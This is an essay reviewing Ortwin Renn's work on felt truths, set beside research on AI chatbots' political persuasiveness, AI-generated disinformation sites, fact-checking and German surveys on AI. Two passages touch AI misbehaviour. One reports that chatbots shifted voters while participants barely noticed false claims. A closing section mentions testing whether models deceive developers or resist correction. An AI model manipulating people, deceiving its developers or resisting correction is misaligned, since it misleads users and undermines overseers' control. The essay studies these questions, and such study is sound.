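Voters who talked to a bot that supported the opposing candidate moved towards that candidate, Trump supporters by almost four points and Harris supporters by more than two. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

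In these experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. A campaign has to get voters to start a conversation and continue it, which is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun to do this, but such reports do not show how many voters changed their minds.

Before the German federal election of February 2025, CORRECTIV and the company NewsGuard reported on a network of more than 100 German-language websites linked to a Russian influence operation. The operators had filled the sites with AI-generated articles to make them look like news sites, which they could then use to plant invented stories. The number of sites shows how easy they were to set up, but not how many voters read or believed them.

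Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, because exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. But even a good estimate of exposure would not show how people voted.

To measure the effect on votes, a campaign would have to show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional version in others, then compare the results. Even that comparison would not show how many voters stop believing genuine footage.

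## Renn's remedies and the public debate about AI

Renn devotes the last three parts of *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* to remedies. He separates questions of knowledge from questions of value, sets tasks for scientists and politicians, and ends with a ten-point programme for individual readers. He has also co-led surveys on what Germans think of AI and who should decide about it.

### Knowledge and desirability

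Renn called the first of these parts "Knowledge and morality" in the 2019 edition. In 2023 he renamed it "Knowledge and desirability", a broader term that also covers conflicts between good things such as health, schooling and income.

School closures show why the separation is useful. How many infections a closure prevents is a truth claim that researchers can test, at least roughly. Whether preventing them is worth a lost term of teaching is a question of value, which no study can answer. A virologist who says "the schools must close" combines the two, and parents who care more about teaching may then reject the virology too.

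In practice the separation is hard to keep up. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify closing a school, and that depends on whether an unnecessary closure or an avoidable outbreak would be worse. Scientists can't avoid this value judgement, but they can say which mistake they were trying hardest to prevent.

Renn wants individual readers to develop a healthy scepticism towards explanations that immediately feel right, and to check messages that promise a way out of fear. An experiment he cites in his chapter on Covid-19 communication supports this advice. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2020) had people judge news headlines quickly and then again with time to think. Thinking reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. It helps less when readers lack the knowledge to judge a claim, such as one about a vaccine trial.

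### Four phases of the pandemic

Renn's most detailed case, in the same chapter, is the German debate about Covid-19, which he divides into four phases. In early 2020 nearly everyone agreed that stopping infections came before every other goal, and virologists and epidemiologists indirectly decided which measures Germany adopted. From the autumn, people began to weigh this goal against side effects such as domestic violence and depression. When the vaccination campaign took off in spring 2021, people argued about whether it was moral for the state to force them to have the vaccine, or to shut them out of public life if they refused. By the end of that year people were getting used to the virus, and in 2022 the country accepted several hundred deaths a day as normal.

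Renn estimates that during the moral conflict about 30% of Germans were outraged at people who refused the vaccine. About 40% mostly went along with vaccination but doubted it would do what the government promised, and up to 15% were more or less radicalised opponents. Together, the outraged and the radicalised were a minority, yet they dominated the public image of the debate. Hardly anyone was asking for scientific advice by then.

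### Three tasks for experts

Renn draws three tasks for experts from this history. One is to test truth claims. Research teams supply facts, answer questions that come up in the debate, and point out where wishful thinking or a plausible rule of thumb has misled people.

Another is to design options and expose trade-offs. This means working out realistic ways to reach a goal with as few side effects as possible, and estimating how large the conflicts between goals are. A crisis team of virologists alone can't do this, so Renn wants teams that combine academics from many disciplines with people from outside science who have practical experience.

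The remaining task is to organise fair deliberation among all affected groups. Renn calls this a science in its own right. His example is Baden-Württemberg's citizens' forum on the pandemic, which he says gave the state government important ideas and got a mostly favourable public response. He does not name a decision that the government changed because of it.

Renn doesn't match tasks to phases, but the German debate from autumn 2020 clearly lacked an open account of trade-offs. The moral conflict of 2021 is harder for him, because deliberation consists of argument, which he says seldom settles moral debates. He answers that experts, politicians and citizens must set up and practise their cooperation before a crisis, because there is no time to do so once it starts. This is sensible, since people can agree more easily on how to weigh schooling against infections before they know whose school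 will close. But the members of a forum that met in 2019 would hardly have foreseen the fight over vaccine passes.

Renn could have said more about how people accepted the deaths in 2022. This was a large decision about values, but people stopped paying attention, and no forum or parliament openly made it.

### Early warnings and deaths

In the book's preface, Renn uses the pandemic to show that false beliefs can kill. He says countries that ignored scientific warnings in early 2020 had far more deaths than countries that acted on them. His evidence is excess mortality in April 2020, meaning deaths above the average of the previous five years. It was 32% in both the United States and Sweden, 16% in Brazil, 14% in Germany and 2% in Taiwan.

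One month is too short for this comparison. Brazil's figure is almost level with Germany's only because the virus reached most Brazilians later. Renn adds in a footnote that excess mortality in Germany was 39% at the end of December 2020, above the Swedish and American figures for April. He blames measures that came too late and did not go far enough. So Germany is an example of heeding the warnings in April but not in December.

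Longer periods change the ranking further. Sweden kept its primary schools and restaurants open in the first wave and had a disastrous April 2020, but over two years it did no worse than Germany. The World Health Organization's revised estimates for 2020 and 2021 put excess deaths at about 73 per 100,000 people a year in Germany and 66 in Sweden.

Taiwan's record supports Renn better. It had fewer than 1,000 confirmed Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021 and about 15,000 a year later, after loosening its controls. Even then, its confirmed deaths per head were about a third of Germany's. Taiwan probably saved many lives by keeping the virus out until most people were vaccinated. But Germany could not simply have copied Taiwan, an island that could close its borders. The evidence supports Renn's general point that acting early on good advice can save lives, but not the ranking he uses to make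 it.

### Do the remedies work?

Fact-checks do correct false beliefs. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021), tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. False beliefs fell in all four countries, and most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later. But the researchers showed the corrections to people who might never have looked for them. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2020), found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his claims without liking him any less. That fits Kumkar's view that the factual claim was often not what mattered.

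Besides fact-checks, Renn wants forums where people also discuss how much room the evidence leaves for interpretation, and he wants scientists to explain probability with everyday examples. Few experiments have tested these proposals directly, though there is good evidence on media education.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips helped Americans and better-educated Indians to tell false headlines from true ones, but had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample. They also made Americans a little more doubtful of mainstream news. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues report better results from a longer course, which they tested in an experiment with more than 13,000 teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar. Those who attended a few media-literacy classes over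 several weeks were still better at judging health claims four months later, and their parents had improved too. Renn's ten-point programme is closer to the list of tips than to the course, and because it appears in a book about felt truths, it reaches people who already chose to read about the subject.

Citizens' forums can bring opponents closer together. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) invited more than 500 American voters to a long weekend of moderated discussion. On the issues that had divided them most, Republicans and Democrats generally moved towards each other, while a control group changed much less. However, most citizens do not take part in such forums.

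In 2024 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, ran a citizens' forum on disinformation, the "Forum gegen Fakes", with Germany's federal interior ministry as a partner. Over 400,000 people took part online, and a council of 120 randomly selected citizens turned their suggestions into recommendations, including more media education and labels for AI-generated content. In September the council gave its report to the interior minister, Nancy Faeser. The ministry planned to use it for a government strategy on disinformation, but the coalition collapsed in November and Faeser left office the following May. Labels may come anyway, independently of the forum, because the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains labelling duties for deepfakes. The forum showed that citizens can produce usable proposals, but a government has to last long enough to act on them.

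### Individuals and platforms

Renn's programme can be criticised for asking too much of individuals and too little of the companies that run the platforms. The first criticism is partly unfair, because the third edition has 52 pages on the tasks for politics and science and only 14 on the programme for individuals. Renn also says in the introduction that many of his proposals depend on decision-makers doing their share.

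The second half is more convincing. Renn addresses business leaders, and he opens his Covid-19 chapter by blaming digital media for blurring fact and assertion. But the three expert tasks in that chapter include nothing for social media companies. The EU has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for public debate.

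This omission may not matter much for echo chambers, since the experiment that cut like-minded posts on Facebook did not measurably reduce polarisation. But it matters a great deal for AI persuasion. Participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed which chatbot claims were false, so telling readers to be more careful is no use. The companies that train the models have much more control than readers do over how persuasive and accurate the models are.

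### What Germans think about AI

The TechnikRadar is a survey of German attitudes to technology that acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, has run since 2017. Renn leads it with the communication researcher Mike Schäfer. For the 2025 edition, the polling company forsa questioned 2,003 German speakers aged 16 and over online, according to acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025). The academy announced the results on 26 June in *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* (2025).

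The next edition, acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), came out on 4 August 2026 and focused on security. Its 2,009 respondents rated usefulness and risk from 0 to 10. Acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026) reports the average ratings.

| Use of AI | Survey | Useful | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnostics | 2025 | 66% | 34% |
| Producing content | 2025 | 52% | 44% |
| Autonomous AI agents | 2025 | 38% | 34% |
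| Medicine and care | 2026 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Private use | 2026 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

Germans' views of AI depend on what it is used for. They like it best where they can imagine benefiting from it, for instance as patients. Experience with AI also seems to affect their views. According to acatech, half of those who had used generative AI in 2025 said it had saved them work, though 45% found the results only partly correct. Nine in ten respondents wanted labels on AI-generated content. In the experiment on British policy issues, however, a plain label barely reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness.

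In 2025, 45% of respondents wanted citizens to have more say in decisions about controversial technologies, and 18% were against. Among voters of the AfD and the BSW, a newer populist party, 65% wanted this. Only 9% of respondents thought the government told them enough about the consequences of technology. 48% trusted scientists and other professionals in such decisions. Renn said in the acatech announcement that scientific expertise "plays an indispensable role in nearly all political factions". He called on academies to invest more in communication and to support fact-based and fair forms of participation.

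That is a generous reading of 48%, and the 2026 results make it look more so. acatech reports that in 2026, 55% wanted citizens to have a greater say, 38% wanted scientists and experts to be the main decision-makers, and only 9% wanted technology companies to decide. If forsa used the same questions in both years, support for citizen participation rose by ten points while support for expert decision-making fell by the same amount.

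In 2026, 58% of Germans considered science a credible source on security matters, more than the federal government (37%) or newspapers (24%), so the decline does not show that they have stopped believing scientists. People can trust an expert's facts and still want to make the decision themselves. Renn recommends this separation of knowledge and value. But the gap in trust in science between graduates (79%) and everyone else (50%) should worry him.

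Only 6% of respondents found AI applications such as ChatGPT credible on security, although 38% said they turned to AI for advice. This suggests that people use AI without trusting it very far, though the two questions cover different subjects.

The academy also points out that respondents rated cyberattacks and AI-based fraud as the greatest threat, although only 9% had experienced a cyberattack in the past year. This fear need not be a felt truth, because the question was about threats to Germany's security. Someone who has never experienced a cyberattack can reasonably fear one on a power station.

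In his public comments on AI in these surveys, Renn discusses who should have a say and who should inform the public, but does not estimate how dangerous AI is.

### Three statements about AI

Renn's distinctions can help to sort the debate about AI, although he has not applied them to the following statements himself.

The first comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, where length means the time a skilled human needs for a task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. This is a truth claim, and it meets the intersubjective condition fairly well because other researchers with the same tasks and models could repeat the measurement. Most people lack the means to do this and will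 have to trust METR or somebody who has checked its work. The tasks are also mostly about software, and "AI will soon do my job" is a different truth claim that needs evidence about that job.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% risk that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported the estimate and added that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. The estimate only needs to be sincere to count as a report of what Hubinger believes, but it is also a truth claim about the world, which nobody can test by counting because there is no series of comparable cases. Humanity's survival over the next ten years would not show that a 10% estimate was wrong.

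The estimate should not be dismissed as a felt truth, because researchers can test some of the reasoning behind it, such as whether models deceive their developers or resist correction. In Renn's formula for uncertain knowledge, "definitely not E" marks what can be ruled out. People who call extinction science fiction put it under E, while Hubinger considers it possible. Anyone who rules it out should explain why, just as anyone who gives a percentage should explain where it comes from.

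"AI should advise but not decide" is a value judgement. In a similar summary of the 2026 survey, Renn and Schäfer write that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-making authority. Only 15% of respondents had no problem with AI making decisions for them, and 48% feared losing control over their own decisions. These figures are truth claims about public opinion and don't show that the opinion is right.

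Facts still bear on whether a human should have the last word. Only 6% of the TechnikRadar's respondents thought that AI tools make better decisions than they do, and researchers can check whether that is true for a given kind of decision. If an AI system diagnosed a disease more accurately than doctors, more patients could die if a doctor always had the last word. Some patients might accept that risk to keep a human responsible. Experts could estimate the number of extra deaths, and a citizens' forum could discuss whether to accept them. The TechnikRadar results can't settle that question, because its questions were about people handing over their own decisions, not about a hospital or a court using AI to decide about somebody else.
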